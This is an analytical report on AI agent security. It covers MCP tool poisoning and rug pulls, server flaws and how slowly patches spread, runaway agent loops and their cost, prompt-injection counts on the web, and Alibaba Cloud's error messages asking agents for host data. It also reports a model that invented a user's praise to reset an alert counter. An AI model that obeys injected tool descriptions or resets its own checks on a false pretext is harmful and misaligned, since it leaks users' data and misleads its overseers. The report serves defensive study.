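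Users reject limits most clearly in coding agents, often by switching off permission checks before they start. When Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, it replaced most approval requests with auto mode, which relies on models, rather than with a stricter limit in code. That probably made many users safer, since the approvals had been catching so little, but it isn't the kind of guarantee that supporters of the design view want.

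In October 2025, even Willison gave a talk about getting "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible while worrying deeply about the risks. Three months later he described the rise of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to its owner's messaging apps. Although it was hard to install, it had gained more than 114,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in two months.

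## Flaws in tool calling and how far patches spread

A limit in code protects only people whose software includes it. The maker of a chat product can add one for every user at once, but many tools that agents call come from independent developers, who must each fix their own. Some flaws in these tools are ordinary software faults, such as a missing login, and have well-known fixes. Others arise because a tool's description misleads the model, and nobody has a complete fix for that.

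### Tool servers and their descriptions

Most of the public evidence concerns MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI product that connects to it. The client requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The model reads this list. When it writes a tool call, the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out. A local server runs on the user's own computer, usually as a helper to the program that started it. A remote server accepts requests over the internet.

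Suppose the small firm connects its office assistant to a server that looks up invoices. The server might paste the invoice number directly into a database command, which is the mistake behind SQL injection, or it might accept requests from anyone who finds its address. Programmers have known how to prevent both flaws for many years.

But the server's developer could also use the tool's description to tell the model to include the firm's recent mail in every lookup. The client delivers the description, the model follows it, and the server receives the mail, all without any software malfunctioning. This is a prompt injection, and it reaches the assistant before the assistant has opened any email.

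### What each revision required

MCP's specification marks requirements with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD, but developers choose whether to follow them. The table shows how the rules on access to servers and tools have changed.

| Revision | What became mandatory | What stayed optional or only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework yet | Everything to do with logins |
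| March 2025 | Nothing for servers without logins; a standard method for those that adopt it | Authorisation itself |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want an access token | Authorisation itself |
| November 2025 | No general login requirement; new maintenance commitments for official developer kits | Authorisation itself |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued a login code, if the reply names the issuer, and must not reuse credentials with another login service | Authorisation itself; naming the issuer; asking users to approve tool calls |

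The March 2025 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced an authorization method based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token, which works like a temporary pass. A malicious server might obtain a token meant for another service and use it there, so the June changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to tie each token to one server. The July 2026 check deals with a similar attack, which tricks a client that uses several login services into sending a code to the wrong one.

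These changes strengthen the login system, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes it optional for servers, as the first version of the framework did. Exempting local servers makes sense because they can take their credentials from the computer they run on. A remote server that gives out weather forecasts may not need a login either. But the login is also optional for remote servers that can read private files or run commands, and the specification only recommends that they follow the login standard.

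The rules for tools are stricter, at least as written. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate every input, control access properly, limit how often clients call tools and clean up what the tools return. A server with dangerous tools and no login would presumably break the access rule, even though logins are optional. He, Patel and Wang (2026) argue in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* that the specification leaves input validation and authentication largely undefined, and that this is why the same faults recur in unrelated projects. Their criticism is mostly fair, since a requirement to validate inputs doesn't tell a developer what to check.

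The July 2026 revision removed the sessions that earlier versions kept open between client and server, which an attacker might hijack. The maintainers did this mainly to make servers more reliable and easier to run on a large scale. The security company Akamai credits the revision with eliminating this kind of hijacking, but warns that it leaves developers to build important security boundaries themselves.

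For example, a shop's server now has to give the model a reference number for each shopping basket. The maintainers advise developers to check, on every call, that the caller is allowed to use that number. If a developer forgets, a stranger who obtains the number could open the basket, so a version of the old flaw could return in individual servers.

### Descriptions that the model trusts

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack it called tool poisoning, in which the developer of a malicious server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes its tools after the user has approved them. MCP allows servers to change their lists of tools and recommends, but does not require, that they notify clients.

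A client could save each tool's description when the user approves the tool and ask for approval again if the text changes. Padilla's scanner makes a similar comparison between two listings. Ordinary code can do this, but it doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. The client can't hide descriptions from the model, which needs them to choose a tool, and even CaMeL treats them as trusted.

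The March 2025 revision of MCP had just added annotations, labels that a server can attach to its tools, for example to declare that a tool only reads data. They can't prevent tool poisoning, because a developer who writes a false description can also write false labels. When the maintainers were considering the proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust.

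The Model Context Protocol's maintainers decided to call tool annotations hints, as they explained on the project's blog in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. However, the maintainers report that most clients trust a server once the user has chosen to install it, so the rule gives little protection to a user who has been tricked into installing a malicious one.

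Few tools have annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found them on 325 (17.5%) of 1,856 tools from 100 servers on GitHub. Clients are supposed to assume that an unannotated tool may be destructive, but the maintainers say that clients vary in how strictly they do this.

By March 2026 developers had made five proposals for further labels, but none is among the changes listed for July. The maintainers don't claim that labels will solve the problem. In line with the design view, they advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

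Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, a defence that adds warnings about dangerous inputs to each tool's description and prompts the model to reconsider a call before making it. They tested it with GPT-4o on 792 malicious requests based on real vulnerabilities. Without SpellSmith, 63.9% of the requests succeeded at least once, while only one request did with it. The warnings alone cut the rate to 9.1%.

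Even warnings about the wrong kind of vulnerability cut it to 12.8%. Such a large effect from an inaccurate warning helps explain why malicious descriptions work. SpellSmith also depends on the model's judgement and leaves the fault in the server, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who contacts a remote server directly.

### What studies of servers have found

The ordinary flaws in tool calling are of familiar kinds. He and colleagues searched public vulnerability records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" and found 119. They kept the 24 that clearly concerned the protocol, since the abbreviation has other meanings in chip design and medicine. Fourteen of the 24 were rated critical and seven high, together 87.5%. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in developer kits. In 18 of the 24, the software had failed to check its input properly, and none of the six that He and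 colleagues examined closely required a new method of attack.

The severity figure describes published records and may not be typical of MCP software, since people may be less likely to report minor faults. The count also depends on how researchers choose their cases. Shi and colleagues searched public records up to the same month and found 35 vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers alone, compared with the 11 that He and colleagues kept.

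In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) looked for unreported faults by running automated code checks on 222 servers written in Python. They found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%), though these weaknesses are not necessarily exploitable.

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied one type of fault, in which a tool can read files outside the area it is meant to use. Their code checks produced 10,304 warnings about 2,818 servers. They then planted fake passwords and tried to make selected tools reveal them, which confirmed 150 cases. They didn't test every warning, so the true number could be much higher than 150 but still far below 10,304.

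Padilla's scan is the best evidence on servers that people were running. In July 2026 he searched for remote servers in 11 sources, such as package registries and records of website certificates. Over four rounds he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with software he had written. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login.

Some of the 380 servers used other authentication methods, such as a fixed password or key, so this finding doesn't mean that nine in ten remote MCP servers are open to anyone. But Padilla found that these passwords and keys were often empty or easy to guess. In the one round for which he reports the figure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring credentials. He also left out servers that rejected his first requests with an authentication error, so the audit missed many of the servers most likely to have good logins. However, he cites an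 earlier scan of 7,973 servers in which most also lacked OAuth.

Judging by their names and descriptions, 687 tools on the 640 open servers could run commands on the host computer without requiring a login. Some of these may have been experiments in disposable environments with nothing worth stealing.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Only nine of the 41 he had rated critical (22%) were among them, so the critical servers tended to stay online longer. Padilla suspects this is because people rely on them for real work. A server that disappears has not necessarily been fixed, because its developer may put the same code online at another address.

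His software's automated checks also flagged 47 of the 414 servers for tool poisoning. He hasn't measured how accurate the checks are, so the flags are weak evidence of how common malicious descriptions are. None of these studies compares older servers with newer ones, which would show whether developers are making fewer mistakes.

Padilla blames the default settings more than the developers. A beginner can put a server online with a single command, and it has no login unless the developer adds one. He compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two databases that originally accepted connections from anyone and whose users later had to secure them on a large scale. He is slightly wrong about the cause, because he says MCP added remote connections later in its development. The first version already had them, and the rules for logins came later. His remedy is still sensible. Developer kits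 would turn on OAuth for every remote server, and a developer who wanted an open one would have to switch it off.

### How long repairs take

Shi and colleagues followed 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers from the first public report. Maintainers attempted a repair for 41 of them. Repairs took an average of 37.3 days and changed an average of 203.6 lines of code across three or four files, though a few very large or slow repairs may have raised these averages. The other 12 had no repair, and the unpatched ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

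Of the 41 repairs, 37 stopped the attack, so about 70% of the 53 vulnerabilities had an effective repair. This is a respectable record for projects often run by one person, but it counts only the repairs developers wrote, and users remained exposed until they installed them.

Seventeen of the repairs cleaned or filtered the input, an approach that CISA and the FBI called brittle when developers used it against SQL injection. The Markdownify server, which converts web pages to plain text, would fetch any address it received, including private network addresses that outsiders couldn't normally reach (CVE-2025-5276). The developer added a check that refused private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and had the same gaps as the project it came from. In this report's terms, the repair only reduced the flaw.

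Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers, and 19 were public when he published. Some maintainers fixed theirs within a day, others didn't reply for weeks, and some had abandoned their projects though the servers were still running. One public case was an SQL injection in a document search server, and the maintainer has since patched it.

### Repeated faults in coding tools

The history of Anthropic's Git server suggests that a well-funded developer can also fix these faults one at a time. The server lets coding assistants work with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Users expect it to access only the project they have chosen.

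Huang and colleagues describe how a tool in Anthropic's Git server could turn any folder into a Git project, even one holding private keys, which let the server's other tools read the files inside (CVE-2025-68143). Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25. According to He and colleagues, version 2025.12.17 fixed two more critical faults. The server had passed unchecked text to Git's command line (CVE-2025-68144), and it hadn't properly checked whether a requested project was the one the user had allowed (CVE-2025-68145).

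A fourth fault remained in the tool that adds files to a project's next saved version. It accepted files from outside the project, and a later request to view the changes would reveal their contents (CVE-2026-27735). Anthropic fixed this in version 2026.1.14 by adding files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects files from outside the project.

Three of these four faults came from failing to check whether a file or folder was inside the permitted area. The individual repairs look sound, because removing a tool leaves nothing to attack and Git's own check is probably more reliable than a new one. But by Stone's standard, a comprehensive repair in September would have covered every tool that accepts a location. If the version numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the last of these repairs came 16 weeks after the first.

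The same two kinds of flaw appeared in Anthropic's Filesystem server and its coding assistant, Claude Code. The first was checking only whether a file path began with the permitted folder's name, which also allowed access to a neighbouring folder whose longer name started the same way (CVE-2025-53110 in the Filesystem server). The second was following a shortcut from inside the permitted folder to a file outside it (CVE-2025-53109 in the Filesystem server). Huang and colleagues cite an Anthropic advisory for each flaw in Claude Code. Patching one product does not fix another that has its own version of the same check.

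Orval, a widely used program that generates code for connecting to online services, also needed a second repair. It copied text from a service's description file into the new code without making it safe, so a malicious file could run commands on a developer's computer (CVE-2026-22785). Version 7.18.0 fixed this flaw, but the same early-2026 records include another that let attackers run code (CVE-2026-23947). To protect against both, He and colleagues advise installing version 8.0.2 or later.

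Shared code could prevent many of these repeats. Huang and colleagues found that MCP's official TypeScript kit had no ready-made function for restricting a tool's file access to a given folder, so developers wrote their own, often badly. About 62% of the warnings in their study concerned checks that an attacker could bypass, and 36% concerned missing checks. A good function in the kit would protect file access as parameterised queries protected databases, provided that developers used it.

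### Who has to install the repair?

Fixing a developer kit can protect far more people than fixing one server, but the fix takes longer to reach them. The TypeScript kit lacked protection against an attack in which a malicious web page contacts a server on the visitor's own computer (CVE-2025-66414), until version 1.24.0 turned that protection on. For the fix to reach a server, its developer had to adopt the new kit and release an update, and then whoever ran the server had to install it. He et al. write that the fix spread widely once developers updated, but they don't report how many did.

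The official kits now have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A good default in these kits might therefore reach many projects. But the download count doesn't measure how many projects run a safe version, since automated systems download the same kit repeatedly and some request old versions.

Users of a hosted product have much less to do. On the day of the July 2026 release, Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was rolling out support across Claude products.

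A vendor with central control can install a repair quickly but may still take months to write one. OpenAI took eight months to add its first, partial check on images in ChatGPT, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. The maintainers in the study by Shi and colleagues took 37 days on average. The comparison is rough, because that study counted from the first public report, and some maintainers may have known about the problem earlier. Still, it suggests that independent developers aren't necessarily slower at writing repairs, although they can't make everyone install them.

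Updating the client doesn't repair the servers it connects to, either. Even if the firm's assistant runs on a hosted product with the latest protections, its invoice server can still contain an SQL injection flaw that only the server's developer can remove. The client also has to keep working with servers that use older versions of MCP. The database company pgEdge states in *MCP Specification Compliance* that its server supports both the original 2024 version of MCP and the July 2026 version. Supporting both is convenient for customers and isn't a flaw in itself, but it keeps the original version in use.

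MCP's maintainers allow for this delay. Under a policy adopted in July 2026, a feature they plan to remove must keep working for at least 12 months. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) applies the policy to the original method of connecting to remote servers, which the maintainers first advised developers to abandon in March 2025. That method will therefore stay in the protocol for at least 28 months after that advice. Removing it sooner would break products that people depend on, and some of their developers might stay on the old version.

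Hosting companies could do some of what a central vendor does. Many remote servers run on a few platforms, such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face. Padilla suggests that these platforms scan for tools that run commands without a login and warn the operator before the server goes online. He also wants public directories of MCP servers to show whether each server requires a login. Neither measure would repair a server's code, but a platform could introduce the scan for all its customers at once, including those who never read security advisories.

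## Agents that run without stopping

An agent can run up a large bill without any attacker, whereas an open server does no harm until somebody finds it. In spring 2023, when developers first gave language models a goal and left them to pursue it, many of the agents repeated themselves until a person switched them off. Such crude loops now seem rarer. Supporters of the hardening view can credit better models, while supporters of the design view can credit the caps that developers put around them. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to lift a cap, because a loop that only the cap was stopping would come back.

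### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two free programs made autonomous agents famous within weeks of GPT-4's release. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported that it received 44,000 stars on GitHub in seven days. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, wrote BabyAGI in 105 lines of code. According to Fortune (2023), it could, for example, plan and run a campaign to win its user more Twitter followers.

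BabyAGI kept a to-do list. The model carried out a task, added new tasks, reordered the list and began again. Since the model could always add another task, the list might never run out. Nakajima designed the script to run continuously and warned that it could use OpenAI's paid service heavily.

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five short guides to Windows 11. It wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, and the reviewer had to stop it by hand. The request had a clear end point, so vague goals can't have been the only cause of such loops.

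AutoGPT got stuck too. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone promoting a non-profit complained of seeing the same research or brainstorming task more than 20 times in a row. Xiao quotes a user who left AutoGPT running for hours and found that it always output a reason to do more research. Other users reported loops that lasted all night.

Xiao blamed the small number of tools AutoGPT gave the model, and GPT-4's poor ability to break a problem into steps those tools could carry out. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited amount of text the model could read at once, about 8,000 tokens in the version Xiao priced. The two explanations fit together, because an agent that can't complete a step and has no record of having failed at it is likely to try it again.

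AutoGPT did sometimes finish. In the reviewer's best session, it built a three-page website in about 45 minutes and stopped, although the reviewer had listed stopping as one of its goals. The site's privacy policy said the company might collect personal data, which contradicted the reviewer's instructions. An agent can stop without having done its task correctly, so fewer endless runs wouldn't show that agents had become reliable.

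### Limits on steps, time and spending

From its first weeks, AutoGPT paused for approval before each action. Users could approve a batch, such as the next 100 steps, or turn the pauses off by using continuous mode. Early documentation advised against continuous mode because the program might run forever. The all-night loops therefore probably happened to people who had relaxed a safeguard, much as many Claude Code users now switch off permission checks. AutoGPT also has an option to limit the number of runs in continuous mode.

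The version of *BabyAGI* for LangChain, a toolkit that developers use to build agents, has a simple remedy. It stops when its task list is empty or after a set number of loops. This is good evidence for the design view, because the run ends even if the model is as forgetful as before.

Developers can also limit how long an agent runs or how much it spends. AntiCrow, a small tool for running an agent unattended, has a *Continuous Auto Mode* that stops after a maximum number of steps or a maximum duration. DemandSphere, a company that tried BabyAGI early on, urged users to set a usage limit on their OpenAI account. Such a limit can work even if the agent's program has a fault, because OpenAI enforces it. But it may also cut off other products that use the same account.

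The program can also detect repeated actions by comparing each tool call with recent ones and stopping if the same call keeps returning the same result. This would catch an agent that tries to open the same missing file 20 times. It could miss the office assistant that keeps writing to a supplier's automatic mailbox, because the assistant may word each message differently. A looser rule that counted messages to one recipient would catch that, but a similar rule for reading mail might stop an agent that was rightly checking for a reply every few minutes.

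These limits cut a loop short but don't fix its cause, and most of them protect only the person who pays. If the firm's assistant stops after 25 messages, the supplier has still received all 25, so the tool that sends the messages needs its own limit.

A cap also has to cover the whole system. AutoGPT could start other agents to share its work, and if 50 agents each get the full allowance, they can together spend 50 times the intended maximum. Code has to do the counting, because a model may reset the count for a reason it made up, which an ordinary counter would never do. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked its model Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered, and the model invented a message of praise from a user and reset the count. Anthropic classed this among very rare behaviours.

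Users often want limits on tool calls removed. In *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, people objected to pressing a button after every 25 calls. One asked for a switch that would let the agent continue forever. Another predicted that somebody would turn it on and then complain that Cursor "charged and never stopped", and suggested having the agent resume automatically, up to a clear maximum. That seems better than the button, which people may learn to press without looking.

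### Do newer models loop less?

The best evidence that models have improved comes from Anthropic's review of how Claude Opus 5 behaved in training. Earlier Claude models, including Mythos 5, had sometimes retried a failed action many times. Anthropic used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training and found very few such cases. However, it gives no rate, and customers' long unattended jobs may differ from training tasks. Anthropic also says in its Mythos 5.1 system card that its automated behavioural audit covers very long tasks relatively thinly, and those are the tasks where a loop would cost most.

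Opus 5 can still get stuck in loops while it reasons. Anthropic's staff reported that it kept reconsidering its answers and rechecking ones it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings, which let it reason for longer. In one training transcript, it reversed itself 30 times on a probability problem before settling on an answer. Anthropic found the same weakness in Sonnet 5, whose reasoning contained many long chains of indecision. In one of them, it kept recounting the lines in a diagram.

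This problem also shows some sign of improving. Anthropic measured how often a model committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. The rate stayed below about 4% of episodes throughout the later stage of Opus 5's training, but exceeded 10% early in the same stage for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had already reached a rate similar to Opus 5's.

A milder form of AutoGPT's endless research also persists in Opus 5, which does finish but doesn't always stop when it has done enough. On FrontierCode, a set of coding tasks, it scored worse above the "high" effort setting because it made unrequested changes. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored its performance on most of the affected tasks.

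Cruder loops still occurred in products in 2025. Meta's *GenAI Agent Gets Stuck in Loops* summarises a complaint that the agent in Meta's software for building virtual worlds often repeated the same action and output endlessly. Meta archived the complaint in September 2025 without saying that it had fixed the problem. Only one developer had submitted the complaint, and the summary mentions no bill or outage, so it doesn't show how common or damaging such loops were.

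Both explanations are probably partly right. A cap ends a run whatever the model does, and better models seem less likely to need one. The two effects can't be separated using users' complaints, because a working cap prevents an overnight bill even when the agent still loops, leaving only an unfinished task. A fairer test would give old and new models the same tasks and software, with a very high cap, and count the runs that ended before reaching it.

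### What a loop costs

In 2023 Xiao estimated that each AutoGPT step cost $0.288, assuming it filled GPT-4's 8,000-token limit. A small task often took 50 steps, which would cost $14.40. Each call to the model took about ten seconds, so an agent that looped for eight hours could make about 2,900 calls and spend about $830. Because of the token limit, the agent lost track of earlier text, but the limit also capped the price of each step.

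Newer models can read far more, so an agent can keep its whole history. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* points out that agents resend their full context at every step. Suppose an agent starts with *c* tokens and adds *d* tokens per step. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *d*, and the third reads *c* + 2*d*. Over *n* steps, the total number of input tokens is:

*n*·*c* + *d*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

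In a long run, the second part dominates and grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table assumes a starting context of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more tokens at each step, and a price of $8 per million input tokens.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.96 million | $16 | $2 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $87 | $10 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,309 | $137 |

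Running ten times as many steps costs more than 80 times as much. With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Stevens Institute of Technology puts the saving at about 90%, and the last column applies that discount to everything except the new tokens at each step. Caching makes the loop much cheaper, but the cost still grows far faster than the number of steps. The text the model writes costs extra.

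Stevens also says an agent that reviews and revises its work for ten cycles can use 50 times as many tokens as a single pass. The formula gives a similar figure, 55 times, if each cycle adds as much text as the first.

A cap on steps is therefore a poor way to limit spending. Before caching, the first 40 steps of the 400-step run cost $16 and the last 40 cost $246. A step cap also doesn't limit long reasoning, since a model that revises its decision 30 times before acting may use only one step. Even if prices fell to a tenth, the budget for a 40-step run would cover a run of only about 136 steps.

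A program can slow this growth by shortening or deleting old parts of the history. But if it deletes the record of a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it, as agents did in 2023.

### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

OWASP's 2023 list called this risk Model Denial of Service, a name that suggests an attacker overloading a product so that other people can't use it. The 2025 edition called it Unbounded Consumption and ranked it tenth, and in 2026 it rose to sixth. Invicti links the rise to a shift in emphasis from outages to cost. An attacker can now send one cheap request that triggers long reasoning and a chain of tool calls, and the product's owner pays for all of it.

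OWASP changed its recommended defences along with the description. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry describes a limit on the number of requests as insufficient by itself. A single request could start a 400-step run. The entry also recommends spending caps, cost controls that take account of tokens, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when a measure such as its spending or error rate crosses a threshold.

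The higher rank depends mainly on a vote, so it doesn't show that agents loop more often. Invicti's account of the entry also focuses on attackers, whereas AutoGPT's users ran up their own bills. But the same controls help in both cases. A spending cap, for example, will stop an agent whether a hostile email or an ordinary mistake started the loop.

### Telling a loop from persistence

Long unattended runs are now a selling point. Anthropic named long knowledge-work tasks among the areas where Opus 5 had improved most. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that agents complete about half the time. According to Aerospike, a database company, METR estimated in March 2025 that this length was doubling every 212 days, and revised the figure to 131 days in January 2026. A product that always stopped after 25 steps would be useless for much of this work.

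Some repetition is useful in a long task. Aerospike calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task only about a third of the time if it can't recover from mistakes. If it notices every failure and gets one independent second try at each step, its chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and about 95% for the whole task. Banning all repeated actions would therefore make agents less reliable. But if the agent repeats the same action in the same circumstances, the second try will often fail for the same reason.

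A good detector should therefore check whether anything has changed between attempts. A coding agent may run the same tests 30 times while repairing a program. If the number of failing tests falls from 12 to three, the agent is making progress, but if it stays at 12, ordinary code can stop the run. Stevens recommends turn limits that adjust to the task instead of a single hard cap, and a measure of progress like this one could be used to adjust them.

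Many tasks have no such measure. A program can't easily tell whether a tenth hour of research is improving a report. A second model could judge, but it might make the same mistake as the first. For these tasks, the developer can set a budget and have the agent hand over its unfinished work when the money runs out. The user can then read it before deciding whether to pay for more.

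## What incident counts and vendors' decisions reveal

Runaway costs rose in OWASP's 2026 list mainly because practitioners voted for the change, and the same vote put prompt injection first. If OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Supporters of the hardening view could take the relatively low number of recorded incidents as a sign that defences work, while a sceptic could reply that nobody keeps proper records. Public counts depend on how many attacks succeed, whether anyone notices and reports them, and how vendors classify them.

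### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. According to ReversingLabs (2026), a security company, 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by risk. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said the project had never before had enough data to influence the ranking.

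The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for a quarter. OWASP's project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted a wide gap between the vote and the incident data to move an entry. Misinformation, for example, rose from ninth to seventh. Voters had put it near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, a gap Invicti calls the widest on the list. Excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than they need, rose from sixth to third with support from both the vote and the incidents.

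The weights alone may not explain why prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote and, at best, eleventh by incidents, so if OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's two positions, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both measures would have scored 2 and ranked above it. Sensitive information disclosure may have been such a risk, since it finished second overall and Invicti describes it as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree.

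OWASP may have combined scores instead of positions, in which case a big enough lead in the vote would have kept prompt injection first. But Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents. If that explanation is wrong, the ranking is much harder to defend.

### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls the "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it writes that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the count is low because companies have already spent money on protection, and they would be unwise to stop.

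That is plausible, but a low incident count can't show it. The number of recorded incidents equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of successes that somebody notices, and the share of noticed successes that reach a public database. Suppose attackers make a million attempts, 0.1% succeed, victims notice a tenth of the successes, and a tenth of those become public. The database gains ten records from 1,000 successful attacks. It would also gain ten records if attackers made only 400 attempts, 20 succeeded, victims noticed all 20, and half became public.

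Under-reporting could easily keep the incident count low, because a company whose assistant leaked a customer's mail has little reason to announce it unless a law or contract requires it. Poor detection is just as likely an explanation, since an assistant under an attacker's influence uses its owner's account and permitted tools. In the company's logs, a stolen message looks like any other message the assistant sent.

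Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different kind of attack, intrusions in which criminals used AI to do the work. In most of the cases it documented, the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role, and the victim's own defences did not.

There may also be few capable attackers, since criminals have older methods that work well. Or practitioners may worry too much about a famous risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Patel accepts OWASP's explanation, but his distinction is equally consistent with excessive worry. The explanation also does not fit easily with Wilson's own view that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect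 them. If he is right and defences are keeping the count low, most of the protection must come from outside the model.

Finally, databases may list prompt injections under other names, because prompt injection is a cause and several other entries on the list describe consequences. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak a file, a classifier could reasonably label the incident as sensitive information disclosure.

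The following evidence would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop the attacks | Logs show many serious attempts and few successes, and undefended agents suffer far more |
| Victims don't report them | Confidential records, such as insurance claims, contain many more cases than public databases |
| Victims don't notice them | Investigators find successful attacks in old logs that the owners missed |
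| Few people attack | Undefended decoy agents rarely come across a harmful instruction |
| Practitioners worry too much | Losses stay small as agents spread, even where defences are weak |
| Databases file them elsewhere | A second reading finds injection behind many recorded leaks and unwanted actions |

An experiment with decoys would probably be the most useful test. Researchers could give fake mailboxes and fake customer data to two groups of agents, protect only one group, and let both read ordinary mail and web pages for a year. OWASP's explanation would gain a lot of support if attackers harmed the unprotected group far more often, and would become much less convincing if they rarely harmed either group.

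### Injection attempts in the wild

Researchers have begun to count prompt injection attempts. In April 2026, Google reported searching Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software looked for familiar prompt injection phrases, Google's Gemini model assessed whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection.

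Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. Other site owners wanted to keep AI agents away or to influence how AI summarised their pages. A few tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like individual experiments. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

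The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and private email, and EchoLeak would have reached its victims by email.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports totals from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The sites' own operators placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments and similar posts.

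These page counts are a poor measure of how many people are involved. One template, which asked for a story on a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A single site owner who adds or deletes a line of code can therefore change the count more than hundreds of separate attackers could.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to see whether 13 models would obey such text when summarising a page. Smaller models did so up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved clues to the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These figures describe the injections now on the web, which are mostly crude. A skilled attacker would succeed more often. Skilled attacks would also be harder to count, because both searches looked for known phrases.

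Check Point's figures come from prompts that its security products observed. Detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts in May, while the detection rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point Research considers this consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat, because long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents and tool output.

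The pattern suggests that agents are encountering more hostile text. But a detection doesn't show that an attack succeeded, or even that there was one. Three months is also a short period, and Check Point sells protection against these attacks. The company says that prompts grew longer as more organisations adopted agents, and longer text gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Part of the rise may therefore come from agents reading more, as the exposure view predicts.

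Together, these measurements make it hard to argue that nobody is attempting attacks. They are consistent with few capable attackers using the public web up to early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence of how many attacks succeeded in private mailboxes.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

Legitimate companies also write prompt injections. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking such a link could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

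In a more intrusive case in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider, used error messages to request information from a developer's AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the developer had been making ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some began to return errors. The errors contained a long message asking the agent for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools, none of which the queries needed.

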